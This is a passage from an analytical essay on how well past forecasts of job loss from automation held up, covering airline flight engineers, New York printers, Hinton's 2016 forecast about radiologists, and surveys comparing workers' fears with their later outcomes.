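These rates show that flying did not become more dangerous after airlines removed the third seat. They can't show whether a third crew member would have made it safer still, because collision-warning systems, better engines and better training arrived over the same years. Individual accidents support both sides. In 1972 a three-person crew in Florida was so focused on a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed their airliner descending into a swamp. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa, and the three-man crew, with an off-duty instructor working the throttles, managed a crash landing that 184 people survived.

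ALPA has since accepted the two-person crew, which its *Aviation's Safeguard* describes as rigorously tested and proven safe. The union now opposes proposals to cut the crew to one. Its *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* argues that the risks far outweigh any benefit, and *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) develops the case further. Some of the arguments about workload are familiar from 1981, and the union's mistake then is a reason to check them carefully but not to dismiss them. McLucas and colleagues assumed that there would always be a second pilot, and a lone pilot who collapses has no colleague to take over.

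### What the New York printers signed

Newspaper printers in New York spent more than a decade resisting machines that set type automatically. In 1962 their union, Typographical Union No. 6, began a strike that closed seven newspapers for 114 days and helped put four of them out of business, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012). TIME's *Another Blackout in New York* reported that by 1965 the union had won a veto over new automated equipment and the publishers already regretted it. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings. The paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine instead, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

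Bertram Powers, the union's president, therefore seems to have believed early on that the machines would save a great deal of labour, since half of the savings would otherwise have been worth little. According to History of Information, he sneaked into a trade show in September 1973 disguised as an apprentice, and a salesman told him that the latest equipment was good enough to make unionised printers irrelevant. When the printers struck at the Daily News the following May, the paper still printed two million copies a day.

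The union signed an agreement two months later. According to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*, it let the publishers automate typesetting in return for job guarantees for 1,785 printers and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, although TIME's *New York Goes Modern* noted that it would radically shrink their union.

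A union risks almost nothing by warning in a speech that machines will destroy printing, and its leaders can say so whether or not they believe it. But a union that gave up its veto would lose heavily if the machines turned out not to work. An invented example shows how likely a printer must think the publishers are to win before he should accept such a contract. Suppose the contract gives him eleven years' pay. If he refuses it and the union keeps the machines out, higher wages bring him the equivalent of thirteen years' pay. If he refuses and the publishers win, he gets one. If he thinks the publishers would win with probability p, refusing is worth 13 × (1 − p) + p, or 13 − 12p, years' pay, so he should accept the contract if p is greater than one in six.

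A printer could therefore vote yes while thinking that his union would probably win, so his vote shows only that he took the threat seriously. The union's officers had more to lose, since without new printers there would eventually be no local to run. If an officer valued the local's survival as highly as another ten years' pay, refusing would be worth 23 − 22p to him, and he would accept only if p was above 55 per cent. We can therefore infer more from Powers's support for the contract than from an ordinary member's vote.

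The publishers also had money at stake. The Times and the Daily News promised to keep paying printers whose work they expected to eliminate. They would hardly have done so unless they thought the savings would exceed the cost of the guarantees. The agreement shows that both sides expected the machines to work, and both were right. The Times stopped setting its pages on Linotype machines, which cast type from hot metal, on 2 July 1978. The national printers' union merged into the Communications Workers of America at the end of 1986.

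The agreement is limited evidence of foresight, because by 1974 Powers had already seen that the Daily News could publish without printers. He still had to predict that the publishers would use the machines as soon as they could and would not replace printers who retired. He deserves more credit for demanding a share of the savings in the 1960s, when the machines were still unproven.

Other newspaper workers made similar trades. In October 1978, 65 days into a strike, the New York pressmen's union agreed in principle to give the publishers new rights in exchange for job guarantees for all "regular" pressmen (*N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles*, 1978). Such guarantees kept their value for a long time. After a strike in Detroit that ended in 1997, newspapers there offered about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees $70,000 each to retire early, according to the Communications Workers'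 union (CWA).

### Which warnings came true

The table sorts the forecasts by whether the predicted harm happened and whether it happened when the forecasters expected. It leaves out Weber's mistaken hope that audiences would bring back the orchestras.

| Forecast of harm | Direction | Timing and size |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, 1928: 50,000 American musicians out of work in two years | Right | About the right period, but several times too many |
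| Petrillo, 1943: no living for musicians within two years on the old recording terms | Mostly wrong | Wrong, though the terms changed |
| APEX, 1979: 250,000 office jobs lost to word processors by 1983 | Right for typists, wrong for office work as a whole | At least a decade early |
| Jenkins and Sherman, 1979: about five million jobs lost in 25 years | Wrong | Wrong |
| Pilots and flight engineers, 1981: less safety without the third seat | Wrong, as far as accident rates can show | None given |
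| Pilots and flight engineers, 1981: loss of the third job (implied) | Right | None given, but it took more than 20 years |
| New York printers, 1974: automation would end their trade (implied) | Right | Right |

The warnings were most accurate when they concerned one occupation and one machine that forecasters could already see replacing people, and least accurate about whole economies. Inside knowledge helped the printers and pilots predict which jobs would disappear, but Jenkins and Sherman had no special knowledge of how many new jobs would appear elsewhere.

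Unions can reply that some warnings did not come true because members acted on them and won protection. If a union warns of mass redundancy and then negotiates a ban on redundancies, the remaining jobs reflect the union's success, not a mistaken forecast. One way to test this is to look at workers without such protection.

Union agreements do not explain why the office forecasts failed. APEX and other British unions signed "new technology agreements", many of which promised no compulsory redundancies, but these covered only a small part of the country's offices. If word processors had been about to eliminate a quarter of a million jobs by 1983, the losses would have appeared in the offices without agreements. Clerical employment also held up in the United States, where few office workers belonged to a union.

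The reply also does not help the pilots' safety forecast, because they lost that dispute. Airlines removed the third seat, which the unions had said would reduce safety, and accident rates kept falling. The reply works better for Petrillo, whose members won new terms before they went back to recording. But those terms paid for some free concerts and did not restrict how many records the public could buy or how often radio stations could play them.

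The printers won strong protection but still lost their trade. In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a history of five groups of New York workers, including printers, Freeman (2021) finds that unions had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for later generations. The 1974 guarantees protected the 1,785 people they covered, but no one who might have become a printer later.

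## Radiologists: ten years after the prediction that they would be replaced

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave advice about people who had not yet joined a profession, the group that the New York printers' contract left out. He spoke at a Toronto conference that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence.

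### What Hinton predicted

Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. *Is the singularity near*, a page on a radiology teaching website, gives the fullest wording of his remarks. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He argued that the software would get much more experience than any person could. He then added that "it might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already".

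The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice about training radiologists. Hinton knew how fast image recognition was improving, so his forecast of what it would be able to do was worth hearing. But the number of radiologists a country should train also depends on patients, hospitals, insurers and the law, which were outside his field. Gans recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and did not object. Hinton also had a modest stake, since he worked for Google, which was developing software to read medical images.

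Hinton has since explained his prediction several times. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That July, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images in about five years, with radiologists checking the results. He thought he was wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. That would move the date from 2021 to about 2031, though he would not commit to it.

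In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he conceded more, calling it "a bad prediction". He said that cheaper readings lead to more scans, so making radiologists faster may not reduce their number. He also said he had known too little about the work, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not particularly like people and only read scans. He still expects AI to do nearly all the reading, with hospitals turning to radiologists in a few tricky cases, but he gave no date for this and said he did not know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

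These clarifications fit his forecast better than they fit his advice. If radiologists were going to check images and talk to patients, hospitals would have to replace those who retired, and a country that stopped training them would eventually have none.

### What radiologists replied

Others made predictions like Hinton's in 2016. Langlotz's 2019 editorial for RSNA lists similar claims from an oncologist, two Oxford academics and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought radiologists were at greater risk of being replaced by machines than their executive assistants.

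Radiologists mostly flatly denied that they would be replaced. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) quotes Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland, who called it "silly" to think that machines would replace radiologists in 20 years or in their lifetimes. In *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Pesapane, Codari and Sardanelli (2018) argued against closing radiology schools because health systems could not work without radiologists. *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence*, written for the European Society of Radiology by Neri, de Souza and colleagues (2019), also answered "no" to whether AI would replace radiologists. KDnuggets' *Why AI will not replace radiologists* (2018), by a specialist in AI for radiology, argued for training more of them.

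These writers had an obvious interest in recruitment. Siegel worried that the hype would put off medical students, and a contributor from the American College of Radiology complained in HealthManagement's *Do AI and machine learning herald the end of radiology?* (2018) that some colleagues were dissuading them. Langlotz's editorial discloses consulting fees or stock options from several AI companies and research contracts with three makers of scanners. A forecast that radiologists would keep their jobs and use AI suited both his profession and those companies.

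A few people in the field disagreed and, unlike most of the reassuring writers, gave dates. AuntMinnie's *From king to data scientist* reported that Edward Lyons, a former president of the Canadian Association of Radiologists, expected computers to read CT, MRI and PET scans by 2035. According to *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, Robert Schier, a neuroradiologist in California, thought that within 10 to 20 years machines alone would read most scans and send the results straight to the patient's doctor. A mostly retired radiologist had "no doubt" in *Is the singularity near* (2022) that computers would outread the best radiologists within a decade, and noted that he had no job to worry about.

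### What the surveys found

In late 2018 the European Society of Radiology asked its 24,000 members how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next five to ten years. Of the 675 who completed the survey, 32 per cent expected more jobs, 23 per cent expected fewer and 44 per cent expected no effect (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*).

The following spring, *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) asked radiologists and trainees, most of them European, from 54 countries whether AI endangered the job of diagnostic radiologist. About 62 per cent said no, 13 per cent yes and 25 per cent maybe. The researchers combined the last two groups and reported that 38 per cent feared replacement. That overstates the alarm, because 82 per cent of this group, when asked for their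 reasons, expected the radiologist's role to change without replacement. Only 65 people, about 6 per cent of the sample, expected full replacement or a fall in demand.

Fear of replacement was less common among older respondents, who had fewer working years to lose. It was more common among those with a basic knowledge of AI and less common among those who knew more. Knowledge may have reduced their fear, but radiologists who liked the technology were also more likely to study it. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* reports that 89 per cent of Italian radiologists surveyed in 2021 were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI. More of them feared a loss of reputation relative to other doctors than feared losing their jobs.

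Under 3 per cent of the European society's members completed its survey, and response rates in Huisman's survey ranged from 2 to 14 per cent across the three national societies that emailed their members. Radiologists interested in AI were probably more willing to answer.

The European society repeated its survey in early 2024. Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI on radiology*, found that the balance had reversed, with 28 per cent expecting fewer jobs and 20 per cent expecting more. Use of AI had risen from 20 to 48 per cent. Some of the shift may reflect a change in who answered, because fully qualified radiologists made up 94 per cent of respondents in 2018 but only 61 per cent in 2024.

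### How both sides scored

| | Hinton in 2016 | Most radiologists, 2016–2019 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software reads images better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Good at common findings, far from the full range | As good or better on some tasks |
| Adoption | AI interprets most images and radiologists check (as he explained in 2025) | Slow, because of regulation, payment and legal responsibility | Common as an aid, with a physician still doing the final reading |
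| Employment | Plenty already, so train no more | Jobs change but remain | More radiologists, with higher pay |

Hinton's forecast of what AI would be able to do was wrong about five years and partly right about ten. Knowable Magazine argued in 2026 that he had been prescient, since software now matches or exceeds radiologists in reading certain images. But Gans, drawing on a 2025 article by Deena Mousa, says most products answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. In 2019, Langlotz wrote that AI could recognise common diseases but was a long way from recognising rare ones. His assessment was a better guide to the next few years than Hinton's forecast.

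Radiologists predicted the adoption of AI more accurately. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reprinted CNN report. Hospitals use the radiology devices mainly to decide which scans are urgent, sharpen images and help summarise reports.

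On employment, Hinton's advice was wrong. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. The Mayo Clinic, which has used AI extensively, has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400 (*NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, Radiology Business). Training takes at least five years, so if American hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2017, the first missing class would have been that of about 2022. At roughly 1,000 graduates a year, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists, or 13 per cent of the workforce.

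The number of practising radiologists is a weaker test of demand than it seems, because nearly everyone practising in 2021 had started training before Hinton made his prediction, and the number of training places limits how many can join. A fall in demand would show up first in pay and vacancies.

Radiologists' pay has risen. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Gans gives $520,000, which may come from an earlier survey, and puts it 48 per cent above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent over that decade, so pay rose by about 9 per cent after inflation.

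Estimates of the shortage vary widely. In May 2026 the recruitment platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open job advertisements, equal to about 20 per cent of the 37,482 radiologists who were enrolled in 2023 to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. Only 1,470 of the advertisements, equal to about 4 per cent of that workforce, had been open for more than 60 days. HRSA, the federal agency that tracked the supply of pharmacists, expects the country to have 90 per cent of the radiologists it needs in 2038, a shortage of 10 per cent.

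The three figures measure different things. The 20 per cent includes jobs that employers will fill within weeks, openings left by radiologists who changed employers, and possibly duplicates. The 10 per cent is a model's projection for a future year. The 4 per cent comes closest to the share of jobs that employers are struggling to fill now, although it may include some that just take a long time to fill. The shortage is real, but the share of posts that are hard to fill is much closer to 4 per cent than to 20.

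### Why the number of radiologists rose

American radiologists' case loads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more people had health insurance. Hinton now attributes part of this to the demand response. But the rise works out at 3.2 per cent a year, and *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the same growth rate for British imaging before AI was in wide use. The comparison is rough, because the countries and periods differ, but it suggests that most of the extra scans would have happened without AI.

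That British article predicted the growth in demand and cited a shortage of about 1,000 consultant radiologists. The better-known American replies to Hinton were right about employment, but they focused on the nature of the job and contained little about the number of scans, which was probably the largest factor.

Radiologists were better at predicting what would slow automation. In March 2018 the radiologist Keith Dreyer and the management scholar Thomas Davenport published four reasons why most radiologists would keep their jobs, summarised in Ridley's *4 reasons why AI won't replace radiologists*. They argued that radiologists do much besides interpreting images, that hospitals were not ready to fit AI into their routines, that nobody had pooled enough labelled scans to train it, and that regulators and insurers would have to change their rules.

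The rules have mattered a great deal. The US public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that let software read alone would lose that income, however accurate the software was. A company that retrains its model also needs new approval. Neri and colleagues warned in 2019 that legal responsibility would be unsettled, and it still is. Gans adds that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many more patients at once than a careless radiologist could.

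Radiologists do have work besides diagnosis, but this protects fewer jobs than supporters of the argument implied. Diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time, according to Gans. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach, and some perform procedures. If AI did all the diagnosis and the other work per scan stayed the same, a department with a fixed number of scans would need a third fewer radiologists. The number of scans would have to rise by half to keep them all busy. The share of time spent on diagnosis also varies a good deal. Chang, the co-founder of the AI company, used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift, so his old job would be much more exposed to automation.

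People with no job in radiology to protect made the same argument. *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by Gans and his co-authors, listed five roles that would remain for humans, and The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* pointed out that radiologists also choose which images to take and discuss treatment with patients. Their agreement supports the argument more than another radiologist's would, although *Prediction Machines* left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

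The software's mistakes have also kept people involved. Radiologists' own error rate is 3 to 5 per cent, according to Knowable Magazine, but even an AI tool that errs less often makes mistakes that a person would not. Someone has to notice them, which is hard when the software is nearly always right. In one study, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong suggestion from AI. Langlotz wrote in 2019 that American radiologists had bought earlier detection software for mammograms in large numbers once insurers paid extra for it, but that it had no appreciable effect on their accuracy.

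Radiologists were less accurate about how AI would change their working day. Pesapane et al. expected it to free time for patients and colleagues, as pharmacists had expected of robots. In 2018, 38 per cent of respondents to the European society's survey expected a lighter reporting workload. Chang told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists read more scans every year for lower fees and are burning out. The share of American radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022.

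### What the prediction did to recruitment

Some students believed Hinton or the people who repeated him. A trainee radiologist who was at university in 2016 wrote in The New Republic in 2024 about knowing people who chose other careers because of such predictions. In São Paulo, 11 of the 26 medical students who had once considered radiology had dropped the idea because of AI, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*. In a survey of 322 Canadian students described in *The current state of knowledge on imaging informatics*, 68 per cent thought AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in France in 2012 to seventh in 2017, but this is harder to attribute to the forecasts because most of those years came before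 Hinton spoke.

The forecast probably had little effect on the number of radiologists in the United States, though it may have changed who became one. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and the specialty is among the most competitive. When there are more applicants than places, others take the places of students who are put off.

In a 2026 survey of Palestinian medical students, *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, 32 per cent still thought AI would replace radiologists within their lifetime. The American College of Radiology has reassured students that it would be "a long time" before anyone but a radiologist signed off the final report (ACR, 2022).

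### A new forecast, for 2055

In February 2025 the college's research arm, the Neiman Health Policy Institute, published projections to 2055. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that the number of radiologists will rise 26 per cent, from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, if the number of training places stops growing, and to 52,591 if it keeps growing. If radiologists keep leaving as fast as they have since the pandemic, the increase without growth in training places would be about 21 per cent. A companion study projects that imaging will grow by 17 to 27 per cent, depending on the type of scan (Radiology Business, *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*). The institute concluded that today's shortage would continue.

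Only days earlier, the college had asked Congress to give priority to radiology. The researchers recommended training more radiologists and curbing unnecessary scans, which would leave members with more competitors and fewer scans to bill for, so the proposals are not simply self-serving. HRSA, which has no stake in the outcome, also expects a shortage in 2038. But neutral forecasters can be badly wrong too, as HRSA was about pharmacists.

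The projections are based on population growth, ageing, radiologists leaving, training places and the number of scans per person. The institute's aim, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *HPI*, is to show what will happen "if current conditions persist". The published inputs do not include AI, and comparing the growth in scans with the growth in radiologists amounts to assuming that each radiologist will read about as many scans in 2055 as now.

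A small change in that assumption turns the forecast shortage into a surplus. Suppose imaging grows by 25 per cent over 32 years, but AI lets each radiologist handle 1 per cent more scans every year. By the end, each would handle about 37 per cent more, and the country would need about 34,000 radiologists. Even if it already had a tenth fewer than it needed in 2023, it would need about 38,000. The projected supply is 47,000, so the surplus would be at least 9,000.

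Some radiologists were doubtful too. One, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*, was "highly skeptical" of any 30-year projection of the workforce. Several articles on Hinton's mistake, including Knowable Magazine's, mention the projected 26 per cent growth as a sign of the profession's health, but the projection leaves out AI, so it cannot be evidence that AI will not replace anyone.

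### Whether ten years is a fair test

The case for treating the question as settled is that Hinton chose the dates himself, and if a forecaster can add years whenever a deadline passes, no outcome could count against the forecast. In an online discussion of his forecasts, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one participant proposed testing whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, leaving aside legal requirements. In February 2026 physicians were still doing most of the work, including diagnosis, according to a CNN report reprinted by GRASP Lab. In June Hinton said that the change was coming much more slowly than he had predicted. Conditions had also been unusually favourable to his prediction, since nearly all American scans are digital, companies concentrated on radiology more than on any other part of medicine, and regulators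 authorised over a thousand products.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work seemed unusually easy for AI to take over, so their survival should make people more confident about other jobs. But the rule that a physician must do the final reading protects radiologists, while call-centre staff, whom Hinton now expects AI to replace, have no similar protection.

The case for waiting to judge the prediction is that evidence of what the software can do has improved faster than the rules have changed. In January 2026 researchers in Sweden published the final results of a randomised trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, but in the trial software sorted the images by risk and most were read by only one. This cut readings by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers, while cancers that appeared between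 screening rounds were no more common. The trial showed that a screening programme could do the same work with far fewer hours of reading, but not that software could work alone, because a radiologist still looked at every image.

Bank tellers also looked safe until banking apps spread. In 2019, Langlotz cited them as proof that fears of automation were exaggerated, along with a projection that there would be 638,000 tellers in 2018, nearly twice as many as there are now. His argument about rare diseases has held up better than this comparison.

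Hinton's prediction about jobs did not come true by the date he gave, and following his advice would have been harmful. Whether he was right about the direction is still open, because the technology is still spreading. Lyons's date is 2035, and Schier's falls between about 2028 and 2038. Radiologists practise for about 35 years on average, according to Christensen and colleagues, so a student who ignored Hinton and began training in 2017 may not retire until the late 2050s. That student's decision has been right so far, but the profession's reassurances would need to hold for another thirty years.

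## What workers expect for their own jobs: surveys and follow-up data

Associations, unions and prominent practitioners make their forecasts in public, usually to persuade someone. Workers answering an anonymous survey have less reason to answer strategically because they are not trying to attract recruits or bargain for a contract. Their answers can still reflect wishful thinking, but they are often easier to check than speeches, since some researchers interview the same people again a year or two later and find out who has lost a job.

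### Other people's jobs

Survey respondents tend to think automation threatens other people's jobs more than their own. This gap was already wide in 2016, when the Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* reported that most Americans expected robots and computers to do much of today's human work within 50 years, but few workers expected a large effect on their own jobs. MediaPost's *Majority Of Workers DON'T Fear For Their Jobs In Automated Workplace* reports that, in the survey of 2,001 adults, 65 per cent thought machines would definitely or probably do so, while 80 per cent expected their own jobs to exist in their current form.

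Newer surveys ask about AI and usually about shorter periods. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* uses questions added to a monthly survey of about 1,300 American household heads. In December 2025, 10 per cent were worried about losing their own job to AI, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, but 60 per cent expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. The gap was widest in trade, manufacturing and transport, where 3 per cent worried about their own jobs and 65 per cent expected job cuts in their industry.

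In 2025 SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, surveyed 20,262 American workers in more than 750 occupations. Most put the chance that automation or generative AI would displace their job within five years at 10 per cent or less.

European workers have sounded more anxious. In early 2022 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 5,000 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, five of them European. According to Silicon Republic, three in five said they were concerned about losing their job. Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. The Boston Fed economists counted people as worried only if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, while a question about concern may also pick up milder worries. The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers. It questioned both groups in 11 countries, so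 researchers can compare what workers fear with what employers plan.

### When the gap must be a mistake

Many workers who feel safer than others may be right. A plumber can sensibly think that AI threatens accountants more than plumbers. But the workers in a survey cannot all be safer than one another. If everyone's forecasts were accurate, the average chance workers gave of losing their own jobs would equal the share of workers they expected to lose theirs. Suppose 100 workers all forecast that AI will take 30 of their jobs, but each puts their own chance at 10 per cent. Their own chances add up to only 10 lost jobs, so they must be wrong about the group or about themselves, though we cannot tell which from their answers alone.

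This test works only if both questions cover the same event, period and workers, and ask for percentages. The Boston Fed's questions do not meet these conditions. If every industry laid off 5 per cent of its workers because of AI, everyone who had predicted layoffs in their industry would be right, and 95 per cent of workers would have been right not to worry about their own jobs, so the gap between 10 and 60 per cent is not evidence that workers were mistaken.

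The two majority answers in the Pew survey are harder to reconcile, and they are unlikely both to be right. If 80 per cent of jobs survived in their current form for 50 years, machines could take over only the work in the remaining fifth, which is too little to count as "much" of the work people do today.

Most workers can also be safer than average if a few face a very high risk. If 10 workers in 100 are certain to lose their jobs and the other 90 are certain to keep them, the average risk is 10 per cent, and 90 workers can truthfully say that theirs is lower. Survey answers are lopsided in a similar way. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 per cent, but 53 per cent of those who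 did not use AI at work, and 40 per cent of those who did, put it below 5 per cent. This is how SHRM could find that most workers saw little risk while Hartley and colleagues found a high average.

### What German tax advisers thought a computer could do

Researchers can also look for errors by comparing workers' answers with an independent estimate. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, did this with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed everyone on the official register, more than 80,000 addresses, and received 1,736 usable responses. Three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees, so they were judging the work of people they employed as well as their own profession.

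Each respondent estimated the share of core tasks in each of four occupations that could be automated. The researchers compared the estimates with the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

| Occupation | Share of core tasks a computer could do, by the official tool | Respondents whose estimate was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
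| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

Respondents ranked the occupations much as the tool did, with clerks the most exposed, but nearly all of them gave lower figures. The tool rated clerks at 100 per cent, so anyone who thought that a clerk did even one thing a computer couldn't do counted as underestimating. The result for tax advisers is stronger evidence of underestimation, because estimates could have fallen on either side of the tool's 62 per cent and almost all fell below it.

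The official figures are also an imperfect standard. The tool takes experts' lists of each occupation's core tasks and calculates the percentage that a computer could do without help using current technology, as if every task took the same amount of time. If a computer could do six of an adviser's ten core tasks, the tool gives 60 per cent. But if those six tasks take up 30 per cent of the working week, an adviser thinking about hours would say 30, and both figures would be right. The tool also measures what computers could do, not whether they are used to do it. Occupations with high scores have tended to grow more slowly, but some have still grown. Brüll and colleagues say in one place that the question to respondents was about 2024 and in another that it was about the next decade. If respondents were thinking of the next decade, their estimates were even further below the official figure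 than the table suggests.

### What changed when the advisers saw the official figures

After the first round of estimates, the researchers randomly divided respondents into four groups. Respondents in one group saw only their own answers again. The others saw their answers next to the official figures for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones or all four, depending on the group. Everyone then gave a new estimate and answered questions about their firm's plans.

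The control group hardly changed its estimates. Participants who saw all four official figures raised theirs by an average of 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.3 for auditors and 9.1 for tax advisers. They revised their estimate for their own profession least. They may have been protecting it, or they may have known their own work better than their clerks', but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

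The new estimates changed the firms' expectations about revenue, profit, training and AI adoption much more than their expectations about wages and staffing. Expected growth rose by 1.6 percentage points for revenue and 2.6 for profit, but by only 0.3 for wages. The share of firms planning training rose by about 5 points from 76 per cent, and the share planning to adopt AI tools rose by 9.4 points from 71 per cent. Plans to hire and dismiss staff did not change significantly. Respondents put their own chance of changing occupation at 11 per cent, and the new estimates raised it by only 1.4 points.

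Brüll and colleagues also matched the firms to job advertisements from April to August 2025 and found no effect. This is a weaker check, because only 1.3 per cent of firms would normally have posted a vacancy in that time. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 per cent to a rise of almost 40 per cent in the chance of posting one.

Conditions in Germany help explain why owners who accepted that software might do a clerk's work still planned to keep the clerk. The law fixes many of the advisers' fees, so a faster office does not have to charge less. The law also requires a licensed adviser for some filings. Clerks were scarce, with more than three vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023. The owners expected to serve more clients and keep most of the gain. Their clerks might have answered differently, since they had the most exposed jobs and no share of the profits.

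The advisers changed their estimates because they learned something specific about their own occupations. General news about AI seems to have less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang randomly assigned Americans to read different forecasts of when job-threatening AI would arrive. Those who read it was only a few years away were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates.

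### Asking people about their jobs and checking later

The three years covered by the tax advisers' staffing forecasts have not yet passed. Economists have much longer records of a simpler forecast. Since 1992 the Health and Retirement Study, which repeatedly interviews Americans over 50 and their spouses, has asked people with jobs for the percentage chance that they will lose them in the next 12 months. *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (Stephens, 2003) showed that the answers predicted later job losses even after allowing for demographic differences between workers.

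*Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) used 26,640 answers from the same study. On average, people put their chance of losing their job within the year at 15.7 per cent, but only 3.1 per cent lost it involuntarily. *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* (Dickerson and Green, 2009) found a smaller exaggeration in Germany and Australia, where people put the risk at about twice its actual level.

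| Workers and period | Average stated chance | Share who lost jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, mostly over 50, 1992–2013 | 15.7% in 12 months | 3.1% | Hendren |
| Germans, 1999–2005 | 21.4% in two years | 9.7% | Dickerson and Green |
| Australians, 2001–2007 | 10.1% in 12 months | 4.9% | Dickerson and Green |
| Americans of working age, 2024 | 13% in 12 months | 16% | Hartley and colleagues |

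The last row points the other way, probably because the studies counted job loss differently. Hendren counted only people who left a job involuntarily, not those who quit or retired. Hartley and colleagues compared answers from one survey with a broader rate of job loss from another. Whether workers seem too pessimistic therefore depends partly on which departures count as losing a job.

Most of the other evidence suggests that workers are too pessimistic about losing their jobs. Hartmann and Leth-Petersen, in *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and (Self-)Insurance*, linked Danish survey answers to government records and found that people overestimated their risk of unemployment, although their answers did help to predict it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021) found that most workers overestimated their risk of job loss year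 after year, and by more during the 2001 downturn and the global financial crisis.

### Right about who, wrong about how many

In Hendren's data, a worker who put their risk of losing their job 10 percentage points higher than a colleague did was only 0.8 points more likely to lose it, after allowing for things an insurer could see, such as age, pay, occupation and years in the job. In the Australian central bank's study, the difference was between 1 and 1.8 points. If workers predicted perfectly, it would be 10 points.

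The answers still sort people fairly well by risk. Among German employees who called job loss certain, 42 per cent lost their jobs within two years, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who gave it no chance. In Hendren's American sample, 1.9 per cent of people who answered zero still lost their jobs. Workers were much better at judging whether they were at more risk than others than at estimating the probability. The German tax advisers also ranked the four occupations well, but their estimates were too low, whereas these workers' estimates were too high.

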